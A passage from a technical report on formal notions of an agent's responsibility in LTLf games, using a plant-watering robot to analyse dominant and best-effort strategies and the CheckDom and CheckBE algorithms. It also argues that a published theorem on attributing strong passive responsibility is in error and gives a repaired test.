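- it could guarantee the outcome from the start and never lost that ability;
- one of its moves removed the last possibility of avoiding the outcome.

The first requirement deals with cases such as a doctor who leaves a critically ill patient untreated for six days and cures them on the seventh. The treatment removed the last chance of a bad result, but the patient might have died before then.

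Under this definition, the second robot in the plant example is not responsible on the day with morning rain, because the rain had already made a dry plant impossible. If the morning had been dry, the robot's evening watering would have met both requirements. The verdict therefore depends on the weather and can no longer be known at dawn.

### Harm that is likely but not certain

The first condition requires a guarantee, so a single exception defeats it. Suppose the robot never waters a plant in a desert where it rains one day in a thousand. If E allows rain, the robot is not actively responsible for the plant staying dry, however many days pass without rain. If the modeller treats rain as impossible, the robot is actively responsible on each of those days.

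An agent also does not force an outcome if another agent could have prevented it. In Parker and colleagues' junction example, both cars drive forward at the same moment and collide. The first car is not actively responsible for the collision, because the second could have waited.

An agent can always avoid active responsibility for a harm. If the harm is inevitable, the second condition fails. Otherwise, a weak strategy for avoiding the harm exists, and an agent that uses it does not guarantee the harm. Parker and colleagues prove a similar result for fixed plans, using a version of active responsibility that also requires the agent to know what its actions guarantee. They suggest that designers could formally verify that a machine will never be actively responsible for violating some value, as a step towards provably safe planning agents.

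Such a certificate would show very little about safety. The desert robot would pass, and so would a machine that causes harm in all but one of the cases E allows. The definition cannot account for likelihood, unlike the degrees of responsibility that Mu and Najib (2026) calculate in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* for vehicles whose brakes may fail on snow. Active responsibility is more useful for good outcomes, where a designer wants a guarantee. For harms, a designer also needs to know whether the agent allowed one it could have prevented.

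## Passive responsibility anticipated before acting

If rain is possible, a robot that never waters its plant is not actively responsible for the plant staying dry, but it may be passively responsible. A designer can check for this possibility before seeing any weather.

As before, φ is the outcome, E the environment specification and σ the agent's strategy. According to *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, the agent anticipates weak passive responsibility for φ if there are an environment strategy τ that enforces E and an alternative agent strategy σ′ such that:

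1. Play(σ, τ) satisfies φ.
2. Play(σ′, τ) does not satisfy φ.

Both conditions use the same τ, so only the robot's strategy changes between them, whereas under active responsibility the weather may change too. For the robot that never waters, τ can be "it never rains" and σ′ can be "water in the morning". One such τ is enough, however unlikely that weather is.

The weak form doesn't depend on how σ′ would do in other weather. σ′ might avoid the outcome against this τ but bring it about against many others, and at dawn the robot doesn't know which τ it faces. The strong form therefore adds a comparison across all permitted weather, which game theorists call dominance.

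For a given goal, one agent strategy dominates another under E if it achieves the goal against every permitted environment strategy against which the other does. It strictly dominates the other if it also achieves the goal against at least one permitted environment strategy against which the other fails. Here the goal is to avoid the outcome, which is ¬φ. The agent anticipates strong passive responsibility if some τ and σ′ meet the two conditions above and a third:

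3. σ′ dominates σ for ¬φ under E.

The robot that never waters meets all three conditions for responsibility for a dry plant. Watering in the morning guarantees at least one watering whatever the weather, so it always does at least as well as never watering, and better on a dry day. In the 2024 version, De Giacomo and colleagues call this form "inexcusable", though whether dominance settles what counts as an excuse is a moral question.

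### Dominant and best-effort strategies

A dominant strategy dominates every agent strategy. If any agent strategy could achieve the goal against a given permitted environment strategy, the dominant strategy achieves it too. A best-effort strategy meets the weaker condition that no other strategy strictly dominates it.

The central theorem connects these strategies to responsibility. An agent anticipates weak passive responsibility for φ exactly when its strategy is not dominant for ¬φ, and strong passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort for ¬φ. The proof for the weak form takes three steps:

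1. A strategy σ is not dominant exactly when there is some σ′ that it does not dominate.
2. It does not dominate σ′ exactly when there is a permitted τ against which σ′ avoids φ and σ does not.
3. The existence of such a σ′ and τ is the definition of weak passive responsibility.

The proof for the strong form is similar:

1. A strategy σ is not best-effort exactly when some σ′ strictly dominates it.
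2. Strict dominance means that σ′ dominates σ and σ does not dominate σ′.
3. Because σ does not dominate σ′, there is a permitted τ against which σ′ avoids φ and σ does not. Together with the dominance of σ′ over σ, this gives the three conditions for strong passive responsibility.

Every step is an equivalence, so both proofs also work in reverse.

In *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin show that every winning strategy is dominant and every dominant strategy is best-effort. They also show that if a winning strategy exists, the dominant strategies are exactly the winning ones, and if a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. The last result holds because a dominant strategy does at least as well as any best-effort strategy everywhere, and the definition of best-effort rules out its also doing strictly better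 somewhere.

### When the weak form is unavoidable

Some goals have no dominant strategy. Aminof and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which the agent picks one of two sides, the environment then picks one, and the agent succeeds if they match. Each choice succeeds against an environment that defeats the other, so neither dominates. Whatever the agent does, it anticipates weak passive responsibility for a mismatch. It never anticipates strong passive responsibility, because every strategy in this game is best-effort.

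A dominant strategy can also exist when no strategy wins. In a variant of another of their examples, dirt appears in one or both of two rooms at every step, and a robot vacuum cleaner can then clean only one of them. Its goal is to clean every newly dirty room in the same step, which it cannot guarantee because both rooms may get dirty at once. But a robot that always cleans a room with new dirt fails only when every other strategy would fail too. Their own version also allows steps without dirt, where this no longer holds because the environment can react to what the robot does in such a step. One environment strategy may dirty both rooms next only if the robot has just cleaned room A, and another only if it has just cleaned room B, so neither choice dominates.

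*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* cites Aminof and colleagues for the claim that dominant strategies rarely exist, and concludes that weak passive responsibility is often unavoidable. Aminof and colleagues prove a narrower result. If E rules nothing out, and a goal has a dominant strategy but no winning one, then some fixed sequence of environment moves defeats every agent strategy, regardless of what the agent does. They grant that this makes dominant strategies look rare at first glance, but point out that the result applies only when there is no environment specification. A specification can exclude such sequences. It can also create dominant strategies, and ruling out more of the environment's behaviour never removes one. How rare dominant strategies are in models with realistic specifications remains open.

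### When the strong form is avoidable

In the two-step day, the robot can always avoid anticipating strong passive responsibility. It can start with any of its eight strategies and switch to another whenever that one strictly dominates its current strategy. Each switch enlarges the set of environment strategies against which the robot succeeds, so the switching must end, leaving the robot with a best-effort strategy.

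Longer interactions can have infinitely many strategies, so the argument needs an extra step. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) starts with any strategy, finds a point where that strategy does worse than it could, and replaces its behaviour from that point on. Repeating this gives a sequence of strategies whose limit is best-effort.

The limit may be a strategy that never stops, but *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* requires every agent strategy to stop. Suppose there is no time limit, rain is possible but not certain, and the outcome to avoid is "no rain falls before the robot stops". If no rain falls, any strategy the robot can use must eventually stop anyway. A strategy that behaves identically but waits one step longer in that case never does worse, and does better if rain falls during the extra step. So every stopping strategy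 is strictly dominated by another, and the robot anticipates strong passive responsibility whatever it does.

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, avoid this problem by allowing the agent to play forever. Best-effort strategies therefore always exist in their setting and in any model with a time limit, but not for every outcome under the stopping rule. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesis with Mandatory Stop Actions*, found that the rule also prevents an agent from using assumptions that something will eventually happen, since the agent may have to stop first.

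When the outcome is yes or no and a time limit applies, every strategy that is not best-effort has a best-effort strategy that strictly dominates it. Anyone who holds the robot strongly responsible can therefore name an alternative strategy that would not have made it strongly responsible. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) shows that this can fail when outcomes have numerical scores, because there can be an endless chain of better and better strategies with no best-effort strategy that dominates them.

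### Keeping the plant dry

Suppose the plant should stay dry, so the outcome to avoid is "at least one watering", and it may rain at any time. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* states that never watering is dominant for this goal because it is the only strategy that keeps the plant dry when no rain falls. It is not the only such strategy, since a robot that waters in the evening only after morning rain also keeps the plant dry on a rainless day.

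Even if the premise were true, it would not show that the strategy is dominant. If only one strategy succeeds against some weather, that strategy is best-effort, because no other strategy can dominate it. To be dominant, it must succeed against all weather that any strategy could succeed against.

Never watering does meet that requirement. Under any strategy, the plant stays dry only if the robot does nothing in both steps and no rain follows either move. A robot that never waters makes the same two moves, so the plant also stays dry against the same environment strategy. Never watering is therefore dominant, and the robot anticipates neither form of passive responsibility.

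The strategy overlooked in the example is also dominant, for the same reason. Aminof and colleagues point out that any two dominant strategies succeed against the same environment strategies. These two differ only after morning rain, when the goal can no longer be achieved.

### Exactly one watering

Now suppose the goal is exactly one watering, so the outcome to avoid is any other number of waterings. If it may rain at any time, all 64 environment strategies are possible. The table shows how many of them each robot strategy succeeds against.

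| Robot's strategy | Successes out of 64 | Best-effort? | Strictly dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | 32 | Yes | None |
| Water in the evening only after a dry morning | 32 | Yes | None |
| Water in the morning only | 16 | Yes | None |
| Water in the morning, and again after morning rain | 16 | Yes | None |
| Water in the evening only after morning rain | 16 | No | Never water |
| Water in the evening only, whatever the morning | 16 | No | Water in the evening only after a dry morning |
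| Water in the morning, and again after a dry morning | 0 | No | Each strategy that can succeed |
| Water in the morning and the evening | 0 | No | Each strategy that can succeed |

For 46 of the 64 environment strategies, the robot has at least one strategy that succeeds. A dominant strategy would have to succeed against all 46, but none of the robot's eight strategies succeeds against more than 32. The robot therefore anticipates weak passive responsibility under all eight. It anticipates strong passive responsibility under only four, including the strategy of watering both times.

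The number of environment strategies that a strategy succeeds against is not enough to determine whether it is best-effort. Four strategies succeed against 16 environment strategies each, but only two of them are best-effort. The other two are not, because for each of them some other strategy succeeds against the same 16 and more.

The verdict on watering only in the morning depends on an odd feature of the model. The 64 environment strategies include one in which it rains in both steps unless the robot waters in the morning, in which case it stays dry all day. Only a robot that waters in the morning succeeds against that strategy. Waiting to see whether the morning is dry otherwise looks like a better plan, because the robot can skip watering if it has already rained.

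Real rain does not depend on what a robot does. If the weather follows one of four fixed courses, watering only in the morning succeeds only on a day without rain. Watering in the evening only after a dry morning succeeds on that day and also when it rains only in the morning. It therefore strictly dominates the morning-only strategy, which would then carry strong passive responsibility. De Giacomo and colleagues reach the opposite verdict because their model includes weather that reacts to the robot. Never watering is still best-effort, as they conclude, because it is the only strategy that succeeds both when it rains only in the morning and when it rains only in the evening.

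No environment specification can rule out the reactive weather without also ruling out some ordinary weather. Each of the sixteen possible days is consistent with some fixed course of rain, so a formula that permits all four courses must be true of all sixteen days, and all 64 environment strategies enforce it. A modeller could instead list the permitted strategies directly, much as *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) compares an agent's strategies against a given set of strategies for its peers. Aminof and colleagues consider a restriction to fixed lists severe in general. That seems right for an environment of people or machines that respond to the agent, but for rain the restricted comparison gives the more sensible answer.

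The modeller's assumptions about rain also affect whether the robot anticipates responsibility. If evenings are assumed to be always dry, "water in the evening only after a dry morning" becomes a winning strategy. It strictly dominates never watering, so a robot that never waters now anticipates strong passive responsibility. Extra knowledge about the environment can thus stop a strategy from being best-effort, although a dominant strategy always remains dominant.

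### CheckDom: two days side by side

The CheckDom algorithm decides whether a strategy is dominant for a goal. To check for weak passive responsibility, the designer runs it with ¬φ as the goal. If the result is "not dominant", the agent anticipates responsibility. The algorithm searches for a pair of traces that shows the strategy is not dominant. The first trace follows the agent's strategy and fails the goal, while the second can follow any agent strategy and achieves it. A single environment strategy must be able to produce both traces.

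To examine two traces at once, CheckDom makes a second copy of every atom. The robot's watering becomes w in the first trace and w′ in the second, and the rain becomes r and r′. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For the first trace, build an NFA that accepts failures of the goal. Combine it with the restricted DFA for E and the DFA for the agent's strategy.
2. For the second trace, build an NFA that accepts successes, using the copied atoms. Combine it with a copy of the restricted DFA for E. This trace needs no strategy automaton, because any alternative will do.
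3. Add a small automaton that links the two traces, and search the product for a path to an accepting state.

The linking automaton requires the environment to respond identically to identical moves, so the rain must be the same in both traces as long as the robot's moves have been the same. Once the robot's moves differ, this requirement no longer applies for the rest of the day. A strategy can prescribe different responses to different histories, so the rain can then differ between the traces even though both come from one environment strategy.

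A robot that never waters misses the goal of exactly one watering on a day without rain. That day can be the first trace. In the second trace, there is again no rain, but the robot waters once in the morning, which meets the goal. The robot's first moves differ between the two traces, so the linking automaton accepts the pair. Never watering is therefore not dominant, and the robot anticipates weak passive responsibility.

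When the goal is a dry plant, CheckDom finds no such pair. The second trace would have to be a day without water, on which the robot does nothing in either step. The first trace follows the strategy of never watering, so the robot's moves are the same. The linking automaton then requires the same weather, which makes the two traces identical. One trace cannot both fail and achieve the goal.

As with ExistsWeak, the second trace must have exactly two steps. Otherwise the search could return a day when the robot keeps the plant dry by stopping at noon, before any evening rain.

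### CheckBE: what each history still allows

CheckDom compares individual days, but a best-effort check has to compare strategies across all the weather. CheckBE does this by assigning a value to each history, which is the record up to a point where the agent must decide. The value is:

- winning, if some agent strategy guarantees the goal from there under E;
- pending, if no strategy guarantees the goal but some strategy could still achieve it;
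- losing, if no strategy can achieve it.

A strategy also has a value at each history it can reach. The value is winning if the strategy achieves the goal against all the permitted environment strategies that fit the history, pending if against only some of them, and losing if against none. A strategy is best-effort exactly when its value matches the value of the history at every history it can reach.

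One half of the proof repairs a bad strategy, as *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (2008) does for games of this kind. If a strategy's value falls short at some history, a strategy that achieves the full value replaces it from that history onwards, and it stays unchanged elsewhere. If the history is winning, the new strategy always succeeds from there, while the old one sometimes fails. If the history is pending, the new strategy sometimes succeeds, while the old one never does. In both cases, the new strategy strictly dominates the old one.

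For the other half, suppose a strategy has the full value everywhere, but a rival succeeds against some environment strategy that defeats it. The history at which the two first choose different moves can't be winning, because the first strategy fails from there, and it can't be losing, because the rival succeeds. It must be pending, so the first strategy succeeds against some environment behaviour after its own move, and the rival fails against some behaviour after its move. One environment strategy can combine these behaviours because they follow different moves. Against that environment strategy, the first strategy succeeds and the rival fails, so the rival does not dominate.

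This last step requires an environment that can react to the agent. That is why watering only in the morning passes the value test, even though it would fail a comparison limited to fixed courses of weather.

CheckBE carries out the value test on automata:

1. Build DFAs for the goal and for E, restrict the one for E as before, and combine them into a game.
2. Compute the winning region and the weakly winning region. Histories that lead into the winning region are winning, those that lead only into the weakly winning region are pending, and the rest are losing.
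3. Combine the game with the DFA for the agent's strategy, so that each reachable state shows both what is possible and what the strategy will do.
4. Search the reachable states for either of two violations. In the first, the agent could guarantee the goal, but its strategy allows a failure. In the second, the agent could still achieve the goal, but its strategy never will.

If the search finds a violation, the strategy is not best-effort. The designer again runs the algorithm with ¬φ as the goal, so a violation means the agent anticipates strong passive responsibility. Because step 2 involves solving a game, this algorithm needs a DFA for the goal, whereas an NFA was enough for CheckDom.

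The table below gives the values for exactly one watering, with rain possible at any time. Each cell lists the history's value first, then the value the strategy achieves.

| Robot's strategy | At dawn | After a dry morning | After a rainy morning | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | Pending, pending | Pending, pending | Pending, pending | No |
| Water in the morning only | Pending, pending | Pending, pending | Losing, losing | No |
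| Water in the morning and the evening | Pending, losing | Pending, losing | Losing, losing | Yes |

After a dry morning, the robot that never waters can still succeed if it rains in the evening, because the plant needs exactly one watering. The robot that waters only in the morning has already watered once, so it needs a dry evening. If it rained in the morning, that robot's plant has already been watered twice and no strategy can help, so doing nothing is as good as any other choice. The robot that waters both times rules out success from the start, although it might have achieved the goal with a different strategy.

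A violation can also appear later in the day. If a robot waters in the evening only after morning rain, its strategy has a pending value at dawn, which matches the history's value. After a rainy morning, the robot could still succeed by doing nothing, but it waters. CheckBE therefore has to examine every state the strategy can reach.

The other kind of violation requires a goal that the robot can guarantee. If evenings are always dry, the goal of exactly one watering is winning at dawn, meaning the robot can guarantee it. A robot that never waters gives up that guarantee, because it fails if the morning is dry.

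The same values show why no dominant strategy exists for the goal of exactly one watering when evening rain is possible. At a pending history, a dominant strategy requires every move except its own to be losing, but at dawn the robot can still reach the goal whether it waters or does nothing. When the goal is a dry plant, watering is a losing move at every pending history, which leaves only doing nothing.

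CheckBE has to restrict the environment to strategies that enforce E. It cannot test for a best effort at "if E, then the goal", although that implication is enough for finding a winning strategy. *Best-Effort Synthesis* illustrates the problem with the Star Wars droid C-3PO, who has to load boxes onto a ship and wants to avoid being dismantled before his rescue. Under the port's rules, he will be dismantled if he stops while boxes are waiting. But an imaginary port might break these rules and dismantle him only if he loads. Against that port, loading nothing satisfies the implication because E is false. A best-effort strategy for the implication can therefore have him load nothing, which guarantees that he is dismantled under the real rules.

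### The case for the strong form

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* argues that the strong form is strictly more useful than the weak one for designing and evaluating agents. Weak passive responsibility doesn't help an agent choose a strategy when every strategy anticipates it, as with exactly one watering. The strong form still rules out half of the robot's strategies in that case.

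An agent that avoids the strong form also avoids the weak one whenever it can, because avoiding the strong form requires a best-effort strategy for ¬φ, and every best-effort strategy is dominant if a dominant one exists. De Giacomo and colleagues add in their 2024 version that such an agent will be actively responsible for the good outcome whenever some strategy would make it actively responsible. They conclude that an agent choosing between strategies needs to consider only the strong form.

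This is a good argument for using the strong form as a filter, at least where a time limit ensures that best-effort strategies exist. But the filter gives the agent no way to choose among the strategies that pass. Aminof and colleagues call choosing between non-dominant best-effort strategies a gamble, because each succeeds against some environments where the other fails. If the goal is exactly one watering, never watering and watering only after a dry morning both pass, even though the first leaves the plant without water on a rainless day. Under this filter, that failure is no worse than watering twice.

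A designer who cares about the difference can rank the goals. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) build strategies for a series of increasingly demanding goals. At every point, such a strategy guarantees as many goals as it can and keeps open the possibility of achieving as many of the others as possible. If the first goal is "at least one watering" and the second is "exactly one", watering in the evening only after a dry morning meets this requirement, but never watering does not, because it does not guarantee the first goal.

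## Passive responsibility attributed from a recorded history

When the day is over, an investigator has a record of what the robot did and when it rained. Passive responsibility also depends on when it would have rained if the robot had acted differently, which the record doesn't show.

Each of the 64 environment strategies consists of six responses, and a full record shows only two of those responses, so 16 strategies fit any full record.

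### When the investigator knows the environment's strategy

In their 2024 version, De Giacomo and colleagues first assume the investigator knows the environment's strategy τ. Passive responsibility then depends only on whether another strategy for the agent would have avoided the outcome against τ. In their example, the robot waters only in the morning, the weather's strategy is to rain only in the evening, and the goal is exactly one watering. The plant is watered twice. If the robot had never watered, the plant would have been watered once, by the rain, so the robot is responsible for missing the goal.

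Different weather could have produced the same record and left the robot no way to succeed. Suppose mornings are always dry and it rains in the evening exactly when the robot has watered the plant that day. A robot that waters only in the morning again ends up with two waterings. Watering in the evening would have caused rain that same evening, and never watering would have left the plant dry all day. No strategy gives exactly one watering, so the robot is not responsible. An investigator who has only the record cannot tell the two cases apart.

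People, unlike the weather, react to what a robot does. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) describe attribution as an accusation in which the accuser names a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, given the strategies everyone else was using. They concede that this requires full knowledge of those strategies, which is hard to obtain when some of the agents are human. They leave attribution with less information to future work.

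Their paper also allows the accused an excuse. An agent is "liable" only if the accuser's alternative strategy does at least as well as the agent's actual one whatever the others do, counting all of the agent's values. In their example, a robot waters plants and empties bins in a shopping centre. It has an excuse for a dry plant if every strategy that would have watered the plant could have led to a worse overall result, depending on what the others did.

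### Turning the record into a formula

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* defines attribution from the record alone. Let h be a complete record that satisfies φ. The agent bears weak passive responsibility for φ if there are an environment strategy τ that enforces E and an agent strategy σ′ such that:

1. Play(σ, τ) is h.
2. Play(σ′, τ) does not satisfy φ.

For strong passive responsibility, σ′ must also dominate σ for ¬φ under E.

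To check these conditions, an algorithm has to consider every environment strategy that could have produced the record. A formula, E_h, describes them. Let Y₀ and Y₁ be the agent's recorded moves and X₀ and X₁ the environment's recorded responses, each listing which atoms were true and which were false. For a two-step record, the formula is:

E_h = (Y₀ → X₀) ∧ ((Y₀ ∧ ●Y₁) → ●X₁)

A longer record adds one more condition of the same form for each step. Together they require the environment to respond as recorded for as long as the agent moves as recorded. If the robot did nothing all day and no rain fell, E_h is:

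(¬w → ¬r) ∧ ((¬w ∧ ●¬w) → ●¬r)

Once the robot waters, this formula no longer restricts the weather. An environment strategy enforces E_h exactly when it fits the record, so the strategies that enforce E ∧ E_h are the permitted ones that could have produced h. The simpler formula ¬r ∧ ●¬r also describes a day without rain, but using it as a specification would mean assuming that the day would have stayed dry whatever the robot did. Only one environment strategy enforces it, while 16 enforce E_h.

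The weak form now reduces to a question about dominance. The agent bears weak passive responsibility exactly when σ is not dominant for ¬φ under E ∧ E_h. The proof is short:

1. Every environment strategy that enforces E ∧ E_h produces h when the agent uses σ.
2. Since h satisfies φ, σ fails to avoid the outcome against all of these environment strategies.
3. So σ is not dominant exactly when some other strategy avoids the outcome against at least one of them, which is the definition of weak passive responsibility.

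An investigator can therefore run CheckDom with E ∧ E_h in place of E. The algorithm can build the automaton for E_h directly from the record, without translating E_h. This automaton follows the record step by step, rejecting if the environment departs from it first and accepting every continuation if the agent departs first. Its size grows linearly with the record's length, so long records add relatively little work.

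The proof also shows that two robots with the same record always get the same weak verdict, even if their strategies differ, so a log is enough to determine that verdict.

Sometimes no permitted environment strategy could have produced the record, and the definition then assigns no passive responsibility for anything that happened. For example, the environment can enforce r → ●w only by keeping the morning dry, so no permitted strategy produces a day with morning rain and evening watering. An investigator should treat such a record as evidence that the specification is wrong, not that the robot is blameless.

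### "Could have been avoided" and "would have been avoided"

The definition requires only one environment strategy that fits the record and would have let an alternative succeed. A positive verdict therefore means the agent could have avoided the outcome if the environment had responded favourably.

This reading is very permissive. Suppose the goal is exactly one watering, it rains in the morning and the evening, and the robot does nothing. The rain alone waters the plant twice, but the robot still bears weak passive responsibility, because four of the 16 environment strategies that fit the record would have produced no rain if the robot had watered only in the morning. If the model allowed only weather that ignores the robot, the robot would not bear this responsibility for the same record, because it would have rained twice anyway.

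When it may rain at any time, the robot bears weak responsibility for every failure to get exactly one watering. The record doesn't include what the weather would have been after the other morning move, and that move could have led to success under some permitted weather.

On a stricter reading, the agent is responsible only if some alternative would have avoided the outcome whatever the environment did, within the limits of E and the record. Formally, some strategy must be winning for ¬φ under E ∧ E_h. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) interprets "could have done otherwise" in this way. In its example, a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is hit by the lorry behind him is responsible for the collision, because driving on would have prevented it whatever the lorry driver did. The lorry driver is not responsible, because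 the lorry was too heavy to stop in time and nothing he could do would have guaranteed safety. In the paper's model, agents act one after another and know the earlier moves, so an agent's guarantee only has to hold against those who act later.

The two readings give opposite results when the goal is exactly one watering. Each of the robot's eight strategies can lead to four different records, and 24 of the 32 combinations miss the goal. The robot is responsible in all 24 on the "could" reading but in none on the "would" reading, because it can never guarantee the goal when evening rain is possible.

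If the investigator knows the environment's strategy, the readings coincide, since only one response to each alternative is possible. If the strategy is unknown, choosing a reading means deciding who should bear the uncertainty. The "could" reading seems suitable for deciding whom to investigate, because a negative verdict means that no alternative would have helped against any environment strategy consistent with the record. It is a poor basis for a sanction, since the accuser can rely on an unlikely response that nobody observed.

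Sometimes an investigator can find out how the environment would have responded, for example by rerunning a software environment from a saved state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a similar standard for blaming an AI agent's failure on a particular item in its history, which is to replay alternatives first.

### An error in the published test for the strong form

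*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* states a parallel theorem for strong passive responsibility: the agent bears it exactly when σ is not best-effort for ¬φ under E ∧ E_h. This theorem does not match the definition. The following argument is this report's own and appears in neither version of the paper, but it is short enough to check by hand.

σ reproduces h against every environment strategy that enforces E ∧ E_h, so it never avoids the outcome against them. Any agent strategy that avoids the outcome against at least one of these environment strategies therefore strictly dominates σ under E ∧ E_h. So σ is not best-effort exactly when such an agent strategy exists. This is also the condition for weak responsibility, so the published tests for the strong and weak forms always give the same result.

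The definition can give a different answer because it compares strategies across all the weather that E permits, including weather that the record rules out. The answers differ, for example, when a robot never waters on a day without rain, the outcome is "not watered exactly once", and E permits rain at any time.

- **By the definition**, the robot does not bear strong responsibility. Never watering is best-effort for exactly one watering, as *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* itself notes. Any strategy that succeeds where never watering fails must therefore fail somewhere that never watering succeeds, so it does not dominate.
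- **By the theorem**, the robot does bear strong responsibility. Never watering fails against all 16 environment strategies that fit the record, while watering in the evening only after a dry morning succeeds against eight of them. Never watering is therefore not best-effort under E ∧ E_h.

The definition and the theorem also disagree in matching pennies, so the problem does not depend on how the plant example counts waterings. Every strategy in matching pennies is best-effort, so under the definition the agent never bears strong responsibility for a mismatch. Under the theorem it always does, because the environment might have matched the other choice.

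The error arises in the 2024 proof by De Giacomo and colleagues, which shows that E ∧ E_h picks out the right environment strategies and then refers back to the proof for anticipation. Replacing E with E ∧ E_h throughout that earlier proof also changes the comparison between σ′ and σ, which the definition makes under E alone. The weak form has no such comparison, so its half of the theorem is sound. The 2025 version repeats the theorem, and as of January 2026 the public submission page for the 2024 version listed only the original from October 2024, with no correction.

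As the plant example with dry evenings showed, a tighter specification can stop a strategy from being best-effort, though never from being dominant. Aminof and colleagues cite a strategy that is best-effort under a loose specification and under a tight one, but not under one in between. Adding E_h to E tightens the specification, so a robot's strategy that is best-effort at dawn may not be best-effort once the day's weather is known.

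Changing the definition so that it too compares strategies under E ∧ E_h would defeat the purpose of the strong form, even if it saved the theorem. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that when the agent chooses, it knows nothing about the environment beyond E, since the environment need not behave rationally. Under the changed definition, the robot would be blamed for not knowing at dawn that the day would be dry. The strong form would also be no stronger than the weak one after the event.

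The error matters to a designer who chooses a best-effort strategy to avoid strong responsibility. Under the definition, the agent will never incur it, but the published test could still classify the agent as strongly responsible after a failure.

The theorem also conflicts with the paper's own complexity results. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* states that checking the weak form is PSPACE-complete in the size of the outcome formula, so it needs only polynomial memory, and that checking the strong form is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. If the two tests always agreed, the same problem would be complete for both classes, which is impossible because some problems in 2EXPTIME are known to lie outside PSPACE. The published argument therefore does not support the stated complexity of the strong form. Running CheckBE under E ∧ E_h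 decides the weak form, but uses more computation than necessary.

### A test that matches the definition

A correct test can use the values of histories from *Best-Effort Synthesis*, calculated for the goal ¬φ under E alone. It looks at each decision point on the record, which in the plant example means dawn and the start of the evening. The value of a move at a decision point is the value of the best strategy that makes that move there. The repaired test, which is also original working, is as follows:

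*The agent bears strong passive responsibility exactly when, at some decision point on h, a different move had a higher value than the agent's strategy had there.*

If the agent may stop at any time, stopping and continuing count as moves too.

The proof relies on a result from Aminof and colleagues. One strategy dominates another exactly when, at every history where they first choose different moves, its value is at least as high as the other's and the two values are not both pending. Suppose first that the agent bears strong responsibility, so that some σ′ dominates σ under E and avoids the outcome against an environment strategy τ that fits the record.

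1. σ′ must depart from the record at some decision point, since otherwise it would produce h as well.
2. At that point σ′ is not losing, because it succeeds against τ, and σ is not winning, because it fails against τ.
3. Since σ′ dominates σ, its value is at least as high and the two are not both pending. The only remaining possibility is that σ′ has the higher value.

Now suppose that a different move had a higher value at some decision point on the record.

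1. Let σ′ copy σ everywhere except at that point, where it makes the better move and then continues with the best strategy available.
2. The two strategies first differ only at that point, and σ′ has the higher value there, so σ′ dominates σ.
3. The better move is not losing, so some permitted environment behaviour after it lets σ′ succeed.
4. A single environment strategy can behave that way after the better move and as recorded after the original one. It fits the record, and σ′ avoids the outcome against it.

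The table applies the test to records that miss the goal of exactly one watering. The published test gives "yes" in every row.

| Robot's strategy | Evening rain | Rain on the day | Decision point | Strategy's value | Value of the other move | Strongly responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | Possible | None | Dawn and evening | Pending | Pending | No |
| Water in the evening only after morning rain | Possible | None | Dawn and evening | Pending | Pending | No |
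| Water in the evening only after morning rain | Possible | Morning only | Evening | Losing | Pending | Yes |
| Water in the morning and the evening | Possible | None | Dawn | Losing | Pending | Yes |
| Never water | Impossible | None | Evening | Losing | Winning | Yes |

The second and third rows show how attribution can differ from anticipation. A robot that waters in the evening only after morning rain anticipates strong responsibility, because after a rainy morning it will water a plant that has already had enough. On a day without rain, it cannot make that mistake, so it still misses the goal but bears only weak responsibility.

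Unlike weak responsibility, strong responsibility can differ between agents with the same recorded history. Suppose two robots water in the morning, it rains at once, and both then do nothing through a dry evening. The first robot's strategy is to water only in the morning, which is best-effort, so it is not strongly responsible. The second robot would have watered again if the morning had been dry. It is strongly responsible because its strategy could never give exactly one watering, whereas doing nothing in the morning would have left success possible. Shi's thoughtcrime objection also applies here, because the robots differ only in a watering that never took place.

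Values also make it easy to compare the strong form with the "could" and "would" readings. The agent is responsible on the "could" reading if a different move at some decision point on the record was not losing, and on the "would" reading if a different move at some such point was winning. The strong form lies between them. With rain possible at any time, the robot is responsible under the strong form in 12 of the 24 combinations of strategy and record that miss exactly one watering, in all 24 on the "could" reading, and in none on the "would" reading. The robot that let its plant go without water on a dry day is responsible on all three, since watering in the morning would have guaranteed at least one watering.

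An algorithm for the repaired test can reuse most of CheckBE. The algorithm solves the same game under E, follows the record through it, and compares the values at each decision point. Its running time is at most doubly exponential in the sizes of the outcome formula and E, and polynomial in the sizes of the strategy and the record, so the published upper bound still holds.

The published lower bound needs a new proof. For any LTLf goal ψ, the new proof gives the agent a choice in the first step. If it gambles, it succeeds only if the environment makes a certain atom true in that step. If it declines, it has to achieve ψ from the next step onwards. If the agent's strategy was to gamble and it lost in the recorded history, declining had a higher value only if the agent could have guaranteed ψ, because the gambling strategy was pending at the start. Deciding strong responsibility is therefore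 at least as hard as deciding whether a winning strategy for ψ exists, which is 2EXPTIME-complete. A similar construction works for E. The stated complexity is therefore correct for responsibility as defined, although the published algorithm does not decide responsibility under that definition.

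## Outcomes produced by several agents together

The definitions so far consider the responsibility of one agent and assign none to its environment. But that environment often includes other robots or people, and a harm can depend on what several of them do. Parker and colleagues treat all of them as agents and ask which are responsible for the result.

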